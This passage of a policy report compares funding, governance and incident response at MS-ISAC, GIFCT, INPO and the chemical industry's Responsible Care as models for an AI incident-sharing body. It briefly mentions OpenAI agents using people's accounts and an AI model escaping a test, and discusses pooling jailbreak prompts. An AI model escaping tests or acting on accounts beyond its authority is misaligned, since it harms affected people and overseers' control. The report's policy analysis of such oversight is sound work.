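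Washington cited a budget deficit when it left, which affected nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left after reviewing its own programmes and deciding that membership wasn't worth the money. Colorado and Michigan also left. By February, eight other states had paid for their own agencies but not their localities, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). Among them were Pennsylvania and North Carolina, whose towns had to pay for their own membership or go without.

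Some statewide purchases were also short-term. Kansas and Tennessee each bought one year of membership from October 2025, and Texas bought membership for more than 6,000 public bodies through November 2026. In early November the National Association of Counties still counted sixteen statewide memberships, so most buyers had probably renewed or were about to.

### What those who don't pay still receive

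CIS kept several things free for everyone, including its security guides and some of its warnings, though non-members get the warnings later. According to its membership FAQ, non-members can usually read the operations centre's advisories online within 72 hours of members getting them by email. They can read finished analysis about two weeks after members see it. The free feed of technical warning signs contains material from open sources and signs that the centre no longer actively sees in its members' cases.

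This is a poor result on the first question, about timely access for non-members. An attack can spread from one county to the next in less than three days, and the attackers may have moved on to something else by the time a warning sign reaches the free feed.

In February Carlos Kizzee, a senior vice president at CIS, described a more generous free tier called MS-ISAC Connect. Any organisation would be able to meet peers, attend events and use the data the centre generates. Kizzee also hoped to offer non-members some help when they needed it, but the details were unsettled. The Center for Internet Security's current sign-up page, *MS-ISAC Membership*, offers applicants Connect as a "first look" at the community and its awareness resources, which seems much more limited than what Kizzee described.

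Paying members also have less certainty about the service they will receive. For localities whose state pays, MS-ISAC's *Membership Agreement* (2026) lists help with incidents as a benefit only "as resources allow". CIS has cut the centre's staff, and new members now learn to use a web portal by themselves instead of being welcomed by a person.

### The elections centre

CIS also ran a separate centre for election offices, the EI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security ended its funding in early 2025. Route Fifty's *Cyber info-sharing looks to ‘weather this storm’ of lost federal funding* (2025) reported that by April the centre's website was offline except for a notice that CIS "no longer supports" it. CIS found $1 million a month to keep the general centre open but did not do the same for the elections centre.

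Election offices that wanted to keep their benefits had to buy MS-ISAC membership, and CIS now sells it on the elections centre's old registration page. CIS has since reaffirmed its commitment to election offices and lists the EI-ISAC on its website again. It is unclear whether the revived centre has its own staff. A specialised service with a small audience and one funder is easy to lose, and a sharing centre for AI incidents could easily be such a service.

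### Whether fees bring stability and independence

CIS argues that the new model is more secure because members no longer have to worry about the next federal budget. The argument has some merit, because CISA removed half of the centre's budget in a day, and no single state could do the same damage by leaving. The $850,000 statewide fee is only about 4% of the old budget. However, state budgets tend to get tight at the same time, and Connecticut, which found the money for the first year, has said it may not be able to continue. In June CIS was still subsidising the centre and wouldn't say for how long.

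The argument for independence is that it gives staff more time for the centre's own analysis. In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) says joint work with federal agencies used to take priority over that analysis. It says the agencies' requests almost stopped in early 2025, which freed analysts to write reports that members like better. CIS also claims that automation and the lighter federal workload have made up for the staff cuts. These claims deserve some scepticism because CIS was selling memberships when it made them.

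The centre's actions in March 2026, days after the conflict in Iran began, provide better evidence. *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community* (Kizzee, 2026) describes an emergency call with nearly 3,700 participants. The next day, the centre identified 57 organisations that groups linked to Iran might attack and warned them all in under an hour. This shows that a fee-funded centre can still act fast, though Kizzee doesn't mention whether any of the 57 were non-members.

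The centre's managers have become blunt about their former funder. Kizzee told county officials that it was "ludicrous" to stop working programmes without notice, but by then the government had already stopped funding the centre. There is no well-known case, under either funding model, of the centre publishing an unwelcome finding about a named member or penalising a large one. It does revoke the membership of organisations that don't pay their invoices.

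Critics of the fees say that the governments least able to pay are often the most exposed. Small and mid-sized counties may have no money for commercial replacements, and they run essential services such as water systems, emergency dispatch and courts. In June, only 254 of the centre's 1,592 members with budgets under $25 million received a free or discounted membership. John Matelski of the National Association of Counties said that larger counties struggle too, because they have more to pay for.

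The objection is persuasive, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of attacks on the localities that left and those that stayed. The departures may also weaken the centre's warnings in a way its managers would find hard to notice. CIS reports only slight dips in the data from its sensors and says the quality is as good as ever. But if small towns leave, the centre will see fewer of the attacks that criminals try on them.

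### Whom a paid AI service would miss

A fee for an AI incident service would probably put off many small developers and deployers (organisations that use AI models built by others). A five-person company that adapts an open model for clinics could afford $1,495, but might decide, as Kentucky did, that membership wasn't worth the fee. The deployers would include many of the same school districts and water utilities that have trouble paying MS-ISAC. Most victims wouldn't join at any price. The people whose accounts OpenAI's agents used in July had no reason to expect it or to belong to an AI safety body. They need someone to contact them directly and a free way to report what they have seen.

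Covering the fees of MS-ISAC's 1,592 smallest members would cost about $2.4 million a year if each paid the full $1,495. Frontier developers could easily afford this, but the service would then depend on the companies whose accidents it was meant to report. There is some sign of willingness to help this group. In September 2026 CIS launched a pilot with OpenAI to improve state and local governments' cyber defences, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot for state* (2026).

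Cloud companies and model distributors could instead buy membership for all their customers, as states do for their towns. The terms would need care, because a town whose state pays for its membership must let the centre share the town's data with the state under the town's name. On similar terms, a hospital that reported a fault in its cloud provider's model would be identifying itself to the provider.

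A government grant avoids that problem and can cover people who will never pay. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a grant of $50 million a year to CIS to make the centre's services free again. A grant-funded AI host would still need savings or other income in case the money stopped. CIS also sells security services, and it was able to keep the cancelled work going for almost seven months while it signed up paying members.

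## The technology companies' forum against terrorist content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) resembles the Frontier Model Forum more closely than any ISAC does, because a few rival technology companies founded it and still control its board. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced it on 26 June 2017, according to GIFCT's *Who We Are About*, to stop groups such as Islamic State from exploiting their sites. It has been an independent non-profit since 2020. Members contributed $3.2 million in 2024, about as much as the Frontier Model Forum took in during fiscal 2025.

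GIFCT has since admitted dozens of other platforms. It also has an outside advisory committee. The Forum promised to create one of its own in 2023 but doesn't seem to have done so.

### How the shared database works

GIFCT's main tool is a database of hashes. A hash is a string of numbers that software computes from an image, video or document to serve as its digital fingerprint. Suppose a moderator at YouTube finds a video of an Islamic State execution. YouTube computes the hash and adds it to the database with a label giving the reason. If someone then uploads the same video to Discord, Discord's software can detect the match, and Discord decides under its own rules whether to remove the video. YouTube never sends the video itself, and the hash isn't linked to the user or the platform it came from.

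Editing a video can change its hash, so members keep adding new hashes for essentially the same footage. In its annual report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) counted about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and about 200 PDFs.

At first the database covered only material from groups on the UN's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. GIFCT extended it to attackers' own footage in 2019, and later to manifestos and branded propaganda. Members now also label hashes by the type of behaviour shown. About three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorism, and only about 2% are for imminent, credible threats. Moderators can probably agree on what an execution video is, but they need more judgement to decide whether a clip glorifies an attack or reports on it. One company's mistake can also spread, because other platforms may remove the same clip based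 on that company's label.

Members can mark whether they agree with a hash and its label. By the end of 2024 they had marked about 2% of hashes, and nearly always agreed. An outsider would find it much harder to check the database. GIFCT doesn't hold the original material, and reconstructing a picture from its hash is extremely difficult, so a reviewer would need the original from the company that submitted the hash. Some companies no longer have it, because privacy law limits how long they can keep what they remove.

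Only members that have completed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. In 2021, governments could not add hashes directly, according to GIFCT's executive director at the time (Rasmussen, 2021, *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen*). This limit is sensible because a government could otherwise use the database to suppress its critics. Facebook's threat-sharing system hosted the database at that point, so GIFCT depended on Facebook, one of its founders, for its main tool as well as for money.

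### From the first alert to the end in Buffalo

On 15 March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT's members responded by creating the Content Incident Protocol, a procedure for warning each other during an attack. It applied when an attacker or accomplice had filmed a murder or attempted murder, and the video was on a member's platform or seemed bound to reach one.

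By June 2022 GIFCT and its members had exchanged messages about more than 270 violent events in 41 countries but had activated the protocol for only three. The third was the supermarket shooting in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022, which the gunman livestreamed. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) gives most of the times below.

| Who | What they received | When |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | First messages about the attack | Before 4:52 p.m. on 14 May |
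| Member companies | Notice that GIFCT had activated the protocol, and permission to share hashes of the footage | From 4:52 p.m. |
| The US government and GIFCT's advisory committee | Notice of the activation | After 4:52 p.m. (GIFCT gave no exact time) |
| Everyone else | A public account of the response | 23 June |

The shooting had begun at about 2:30 p.m., so GIFCT took more than two hours to activate the protocol. Members were already talking before the activation, but GIFCT hasn't said when the first alert went out. The activation ended at 6:31 p.m. the next day, after almost 26 hours. By then, members had added hashes for about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos, and they could still add more afterwards.

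They evidently did, since roughly 47,000 hashes carried the Buffalo label by the end of 2024. One item can have several hashes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but people probably made many more versions of the footage after that first weekend.

GIFCT acknowledged two gaps in its response. It had announced in 2021 that the database would include PDFs and web links, but neither was ready in time. Members therefore couldn't share a hash of the gunman's manifesto as a PDF, or use the database to warn each other about posts that linked to the video on a non-member site. PDFs have since been added, but GIFCT's breakdown of the database at the end of 2024 doesn't include any links.

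Sites outside GIFCT received no hashes, and GIFCT's account doesn't mention contacting the ones that hosted the video. TikTok, a very large video platform, wasn't a member in 2022 either, so it had no access to GIFCT's hashes when it could have used them, though other companies or the police may have helped it directly. The public account came 40 days later, which was far too late to help moderators, though it was useful to researchers.

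GIFCT replaced the protocol in 2025. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes three new types of activation. They cover content that attackers produce, attackers who have a large online presence but didn't film the attack, and confusing or drawn-out events. GIFCT activated the framework 14 times in 2025, twice as often as in 2024. The broader criteria may explain some of the increase.

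### Admission and money

The founders said from the beginning that they wanted to help other companies. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025) quotes their first-anniversary statement about "smaller companies who may have fewer resources and less experience". Unlike MS-ISAC, GIFCT doesn't price these companies out. Since the end of 2021 it has suggested contributions based on a company's revenue, and it describes contributions below $750,000 as voluntary.

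The admission rules are a bigger obstacle. An applicant has to publicly ban terrorist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports, commit to respecting human rights, and support civil society groups that challenge extremism. A website with five employees might find it easier to make a voluntary payment than to publish a transparency report. But the rules seem to change how companies behave. Four prospective members published their first transparency reports in 2024, and two tightened their policies on terrorism.

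GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024 and added seven in 2025. These totals slightly overstate how many separate companies belong, because GIFCT counts some subsidiaries separately. Its list of the database's current and prospective users, for example, includes Facebook, Instagram and Meta. Ghayda Hassan, who then chaired the advisory committee, wrote in the 2024 report that GIFCT should diversify "beyond subsidiary platforms" and find ways to engage higher-risk platforms that are less interested in regulation. Engaging them will be difficult, because a site that is willing to host extremists has little reason to adopt a policy against them.

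GIFCT doesn't publish what each company pays. If Meta, Microsoft and YouTube each gave at least $750,000 in 2024, they supplied at least 70% of members' contributions, and losing any one of them would have cut those contributions by at least 23%. GIFCT spent about $184,000 on the database and incident response that year, under 6% of its total spending, though members' own staff do much of the work and GIFCT may count some of its staff costs elsewhere. It could probably keep both running if a founder left, but it would lose that founder's future hashes. Outsiders can't tell how serious that loss would be because GIFCT doesn't publish a breakdown of hashes by company.

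### What happened to TikTok and X

WIRED's 2024 investigation, *Inside Two Years of Turmoil at Big Tech's Anti-Terrorism Group*, examined TikTok's attempt to join GIFCT, X's fees, and X's role on the board. GIFCT's own documents show how these matters turned out but reveal little about why.

TikTok was taking part in GIFCT's working groups in 2024, alongside governments, academics and other companies, but it still had no access to the database. It became a member in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT announced TikTok's membership along with that of Snap, Roblox, Anthropic and three others, without explaining the timing. GIFCT may have had good reasons to be cautious about a company with a Chinese parent. But TikTok competed for viewers with YouTube and Meta, whose representatives sat on the board that sets GIFCT's membership policies. That would have made it hard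 for them to convince others that they had judged TikTok on its merits, even if they had.

X, which was called Twitter until July 2023, left GIFCT's board at some point in the following two years. GIFCT (2022) named X as one of the four companies on the board, on a web page it must have updated after Twitter changed its name. In its July 2025 annual report, GIFCT listed only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, and didn't explain X's departure or state what X had paid.

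X was still listed among the companies using or joining the database, and took part in a 2024 working group. If X had stopped paying its share, GIFCT had a decent reason to let it stay, because cutting it off would have deprived X's moderators of hashes and the other members of whatever X contributed. The same would apply if an AI developer fell behind on its dues to the Forum.

### The founders' board and its outside advisers

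The board changed its bylaws in 2024, and other members now elect up to two companies to join the founders on the board for a year. Discord and Twitch hold those seats in 2026, and Meta holds the chair, according to GIFCT's *Governance*. If each company has one vote, the three founders can outvote the two elected companies whenever all three agree. But an elected company can question the founders at board meetings, and it holds its seat because smaller companies voted for it.

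When GIFCT invited people to apply to its advisory committee, human rights and civil liberties groups wrote to the four founders with concerns about the committee and about GIFCT's growing role in regulating online content. APC, a network of digital rights groups, has the letter on its website.

GIFCT's terms of reference (2026) give the committee 12 to 15 members from civil society and research, six to eight from governments, and two or three from international bodies. The committee elects a chair, who can't represent a member company or a government and who sits on GIFCT's board without a vote.

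The committee assesses GIFCT's progress every year. The board must respond formally to its recommendations, give it summaries of board minutes, send a representative to its quarterly meetings and fund its secretariat. The executives who run GIFCT therefore have to explain themselves regularly to people they don't employ, which nobody on the Forum's all-company board has to do.

But the committee can't make the board accept its advice. It has no vote on the budget or on which companies may join, and it can't order a member company to hand over information. GIFCT's staff have to answer its requests only "to the extent it is possible". GIFCT pays the committee's chair and employs its secretariat, and the board endorses the committee's choice of new committee members.

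One clause allows a committee member to be expelled for harming GIFCT's reputation, which could discourage criticism. Two-thirds of the committee must agree, so the companies can't remove a critic on their own, but a member might still hesitate to speak to a journalist. The right to a reply may also be weaker in practice. GIFCT's governance page links to the committee's reports for 2023 and 2024 but to only one board response, though GIFCT may have sent another without posting it.

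### The assessment that GIFCT paid for

In December 2020 GIFCT hired BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, to assess its strategy, governance and activities. GIFCT paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. METR and Redwood had less control over their report, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it.

In *Human Rights Assessment*, Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) told GIFCT's founders that only companies had decision-making power, and concluded that a board of four founders was "not a sustainable model" over the medium to long term. They warned that the database could lead companies to remove too much lawful speech. They also found that the whole field of counter-terrorism focused disproportionately on Islamist material, and that this bias influenced GIFCT's effects on human rights. They wanted GIFCT to be able to expel companies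 in some circumstances.

The assessment's scope made it easier for members to accept. It covered GIFCT but not the conduct of individual companies, and it focused mostly on GIFCT's future instead of its past work, so a founding company could publish it in full without admitting that it had ever wrongly removed a video.

BSR made 47 recommendations. Rasmussen published GIFCT's reply in July 2021, accepting some for the following year and leaving others for later.

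| BSR's recommendation | GIFCT's reply in 2021 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Formal replies from the board to the committee | Within 6–12 months | The committee's terms now require them |
| A process for expelling or demoting members | Within 6–12 months | No publicly known expulsion |
| Published summaries of board minutes | Within 6–12 months | The committee's terms entitle it to summaries, but not the public |
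| Human review before a company adds a hash | Longer term | GIFCT's 2024 report doesn't mention such a rule |
| Outside checks on whether hashes follow the rules | Longer term | Outside researchers reviewed the database in 2024, but GIFCT doesn't mention checks of individual hashes |
| A possible board of companies and outsiders | Review in two years | Other companies gained up to two seats, and outsiders still have no vote |

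GIFCT generally moved faster on changes that required little of the founders. It was more willing to answer its advisers than to let them vote or inspect the database. Some of the delay was reasonable for a small organisation in its second year, and human review of every hash would be slow during an attack. But five years have passed, and the founders still have most of the seats on the board.

BSR and GIFCT kept working together after BSR's criticism. They reviewed 11 platforms' human rights policies in 2024, and BSR helped to train GIFCT's members in 2025. This suggests that an industry body can tolerate a critical consultant, though BSR could have lost future work if it had been harsher.

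### Other people's content and the members' own products

GIFCT does somewhat better than the Forum at helping non-members receive and submit information in time to act. A small platform can join without a large fee, and a government whose country is attacked hears about the activation. Most other outsiders get no information until the public account appears. A journalist whose footage has been wrongly labelled has to appeal to each platform separately and can't see the database entry that led them all to remove it. Researchers can reach member companies, though slowly, through the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which GIFCT funds and King's College London hosts. In 2024 the network published 62 articles about extremists' attempts to exploit members' platforms, and GIFCT passed them to the companies concerned.

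Those articles are also the closest GIFCT comes to publishing unwelcome findings about named members. Anyone can read them, and a platform probably wouldn't like one about how terrorists use its service. However, outside researchers write them, and an article about terrorists exploiting a platform doesn't necessarily blame the company. Of the five popular articles that GIFCT highlighted in its annual report, only one had a social media company in its title. It described how misogynist creators escaped moderation on TikTok, which hadn't yet joined GIFCT.

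GIFCT's own account of the Buffalo attack is more guarded. It does not name Twitch, the member service on which the gunman streamed the shooting, although the press had widely reported this and Twitch had ended the stream within about two minutes. Since GIFCT left out the name even then, it seems unlikely to name a member that handled an incident badly.

GIFCT may have penalised a dominant funder once, if the other founders pushed X off the board. But X may equally have chosen to leave, and it doesn't seem to have lost access to the database. There is no public case of GIFCT fining, suspending or expelling Meta, Microsoft or YouTube.

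GIFCT also has an easier job than an AI incident body would. Its members mostly share information about what their users upload, so the uploader is the main culprit and a company that submits a hash looks diligent. Other members can use the hash just as well without knowing which company submitted it. A report that an AI model has escaped from a test, by contrast, is about the member's own product, and other developers can't do much with it unless they know which model it was, what it was asked to do and which safeguards failed.

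The Forum's work on adversarial distillation is much closer to GIFCT's, because members of both share information about what outsiders do to them. Jailbreaks fall in between, because an outsider writes the prompt but its success reveals a weakness in the company's model. GIFCT's experience gives some reason to expect that AI developers could share large numbers of jailbreak prompts through a common database and let smaller companies use it. GIFCT has no comparable record of members reporting harm that their own systems started.

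## Industry bodies that police members in nuclear power, chemicals and offshore oil

American electric utilities have gone further than GIFCT's members by paying the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to look for faults in their own nuclear plants. INPO inspects the country's commercial nuclear plants and tells the heads of all the utilities how each plant did. It has been very hard on at least one member, though it had help from an insurer and a federal regulator that can close a plant.

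The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had just told the industry to police its own standards as well as obey stricter government rules. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the utilities before the accident as isolated from one another. Afterwards each had reason to worry about the others, since another accident at a badly run plant could have turned the public against all of them.

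### Inspections, grades and peer pressure

Three decades later another presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report on the 2010 spill, describes INPO's methods. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. About a third of the team were permanent INPO staff, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection.

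An inspection took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, then wrote up its findings and went over them with INPO's president. INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10–15% received a 3 or a 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

INPO kept the grades from the public. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others. At the much larger dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

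Utilities funded INPO according to how many reactors they owned. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for fiscal 2025. Utilities paid about $950,000 per reactor. The average utility paid about $3.8 million, less than 4% of INPO's budget, while each Forum member supplies perhaps a sixth of the Forum's funding.

Leaving INPO over a bad grade would have been expensive for a utility. Utilities insured their plants against damage and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry-owned mutual insurer. NEIL charged less for sites with top INPO grades. It also required every plant owner to be an active member of INPO or to show that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No owner had ever tried to show this, and the commission thought NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending coverage for any owner that left INPO.

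Besides the insurer, utilities answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants and can order them to shut down. INPO met the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite Rees's later description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could be polite to a utility because everyone knew the NRC might intervene.

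### What happened at Peach Bottom

The best-known case of INPO confronting a member is Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC later that month (Austin, 1988). Most of the account below comes from that letter.

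| Date | What INPO did | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found declining performance and told the chief executive | |
| January 1986 | Graded the plant 5, the lowest grade | |
| June 1986 | | Criticised management for failing to deal with root causes |
| November 1986 | Raised the grade to 4 | Its chairman met the chief executive privately |
| 31 March 1987 | | Ordered the plant to shut down |
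| August 1987 | Told the board committee that the company's improvements were unlikely to last | Raised many questions about the company's recovery plan |
| September 1987 | Inspected the plant and graded it 5 again | Rejected the company's claim that the problems lay mainly at the plant |
| January 1988 | Sent the letter blaming senior management | |
| By August 1988 | | Announced fines for the company and some of its employees |

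The NRC ordered the shutdown after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. In later interviews, the company learned that operators had also played video games and fought with rubber bands in the control room. One witness described a time when everyone in the room was asleep.

In late 1986, Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to sit with each shift and make the operators more professional. The engineers first complained to Philadelphia Electric's management, and went to the NRC when that didn't work.

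Pate's letter doesn't support the oil spill commission's claim that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the shutdown. INPO had correctly warned the company about weak supervision for more than two years, but Pate's chronology doesn't mention INPO catching anyone asleep before the shutdown. INPO had raised the plant's grade less than five months earlier. The NRC also had its own reasons for concern. Its later account of the case lists three fines it had imposed in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by staff errors.

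The commission also reported that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. That may have been INPO's practice in 2011, but it wasn't in 1986. Nearly fifteen months passed between the first 5 and the NRC's order. During that time INPO wrote letters, made extra visits and met the chief executive in private, but the company mostly became defensive.

### INPO's part in the departures

INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's approval to restart. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company then sent its plan to the NRC without properly consulting the panel. The company blamed the operators, but INPO and the panel told its senior managers and directors that the trouble began at headquarters.

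In December 1987 the company refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation. Pate called the chief operating officer and insisted that INPO, as a safety organisation, had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts". After a long argument the company let one INPO manager read the material at its offices. The manager found seven inches of documents and no written analysis. Pate concluded that the situation was worse than the company had told INPO.

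His letter the following month was unusually blunt for an industry body. He called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and noted that plant staff had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He wrote that moving the same managers into different positions would not change the company.

Austin resigned as president on 3 February 1988, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). J. L. Everett was still chief executive when he signed Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988), dated 12 February, but a letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows that Joseph Paquette held the job by 16 August.

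INPO deserves much of the credit for these changes at the top. Its letter went to the directors, who could replace the managers, and gave them a detailed case for doing so. But the NRC had publicly rejected the company's explanation four months earlier, and it controlled when the plant could restart and earn money again. The board might have ignored the same letter if the plant had still been running. The NRC also imposed the fine, and agreed in a letter to a Pennsylvania official that it was the largest ever for a utility (NRC, 1988).

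Pate's advice on outside checks was weaker. He recommended reducing the number of groups outside the normal chain of command that would watch over the operators, because they undermined the managers' authority. He thought the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. That may be true, but without those engineers the NRC might not have learned that the operators were asleep.

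### How the letter became public

Pate marked his letter "private and confidential" but separately asked the company to show it to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's senior officials. Austin sent it to the NRC's document desk with the plant's docket numbers on the cover, and it is now in the NRC's public files. INPO asked for the letter to be made public because it considered the situation so serious.

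INPO reached an unwelcome finding about a member, named the company and wanted the public to see the letter. Strictly speaking, INPO did not publish the finding itself, because the copy in the NRC's files came from the company. Still, no public record shows the Forum, GIFCT or an ISAC doing nearly as much.

The letter may also have spared the company some public scrutiny. When petitioners asked for hearings on the origins of Peach Bottom's problems, the NRC said formal hearings weren't needed, partly because INPO had already reported on them. INPO's findings were good, but people living near the plant couldn't cross-examine anyone about them.

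It is less clear whether INPO penalised a dominant funder. It contributed to senior executives at Philadelphia Electric losing their jobs, which is a real penalty, but the company ran only two nuclear plants and INPO could have managed without its dues. No utility seems to have been large enough to provide a proper test.

INPO gives non-members little access to its findings. It posts lessons for the industry on a private website, with plant names removed, and keeps its assessments confidential. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized INPO for inspecting some plants too leniently and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

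American nuclear plants became safer by several measures. For example, they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns by 2011 than in the 1980s. INPO probably contributed by training staff and spreading good practice. But the NRC was inspecting the same plants over the same years and the owners had money at stake, so nobody can know how much of the improvement came from INPO.

### The chemical industry's programme without penalties

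The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme allows a better comparison, because many American chemical companies never joined it. The industry's motive was similar to that of the utilities. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, found that trade associations adopt them only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

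In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste but set no minimum reduction, so a company could perhaps comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes. One of its directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for doing so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

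### Did members improve faster?

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme using emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

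A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox measured pollution by dividing the amount of each chemical by the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for some very toxic substances and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of one of those substances therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

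They then compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. They predicted the emissions of a facility with *s* employees as *a* + *bs* + *cs*², estimating *a*, *b* and *c* separately for each branch and year. Each facility's score was the difference between its actual and predicted emissions, put on a standard scale. They combined the scores of a company's facilities, giving more weight to the larger ones.

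Suppose a plant emits 1,300 weighted pounds when the prediction for its size is 1,000. The next year it emits 1,200, but similar plants have improved faster and the prediction is now 850. The plant has cut its own pollution by about 8%, but its excess over the prediction has grown from 300 to 350 weighted pounds, so it has probably fallen behind on the relative measure.

King and Lenox found that members as a group improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, after allowing for size and other differences. The programme had also attracted companies that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry. These companies may have joined to learn how to improve or to look respectable.

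When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, members still cut emissions more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test could only detect an effect among the few companies that joined or left Responsible Care during the period. The safest conclusion is that Responsible Care did not make its members cut toxic emissions faster than their competitors, while the evidence that it slowed them down is weaker.

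There are other reasons for caution. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Emissions are also a poor measure of accidents, which two of the six codes tried to prevent or prepare for. And the whole industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

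The oil spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favourably, citing research suggesting that the programme succeeded mainly because executives from leading firms pressed the laggards at industry meetings. Such pressure no doubt existed, but it had no visible effect on the members' relative emissions. No outside inspector told the chemical executives which firms were lagging, whereas the utilities' chief executives heard a grade for every plant.

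### Outside auditors arrive

The association later became the American Chemistry Council and tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (October 2002), an industry spokesman responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. Nick Basta, writing for the chemical trade press, later praised Responsible Care's compulsory compliance and auditing as remarkable for a programme that may have begun as a defence against regulation.

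King and Lenox may have helped bring this about. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King mentioned a federal report that credited their work with directly helping to improve the programme. He argued that effective programmes check compliance impartially, often through outsiders, and use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

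Certification should deal with some of the old weaknesses, because a company can no longer grade itself and an auditor might notice a pollution plan that only covers saving paper. But auditors who certify a management system mainly check that the company has suitable procedures and follows them, and a company can do both while polluting more than its competitors. The study's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether the auditors made a difference. A fair test would compare members' emissions and accidents with those of non-members before and after certification.

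The Forum's voluntary agreement has no published audit or penalty, which makes it more like the early Responsible Care programme than INPO. King and Lenox's results suggest that a signature on such an agreement is weak evidence of how the member behaves.

### Why the oil commission wanted distance from the lobby

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and began one of the largest marine oil spills in history. The American Petroleum Institute (API) had written many of the safety standards for such rigs, and federal regulators had adopted many of them as rules. API also lobbied for oil companies.

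*Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) describes how the American Petroleum Institute's (API) role in setting standards conflicted with its role as a lobbyist. In 1991 the US offshore regulator proposed requiring every operator to have a formal system for finding and managing hazards. API asked it to wait while API wrote its own standard, which it published as voluntary guidance in 1993. When the regulator tried again in 2006 and 2009, API argued that the systems should stay voluntary. The regulator issued the rule in October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and based most of it on API's guidance.

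Industry officials told the oil spill commission that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already meet. The commission recommended that the industry create a safety institute with inspectors, somewhat like INPO. It wanted the institute kept separate from API, mainly because API worked by consensus among its members and so was poorly suited to forcing them to change, and because the public would not trust a safety body that belonged to an organisation with a record of opposing safety rules.

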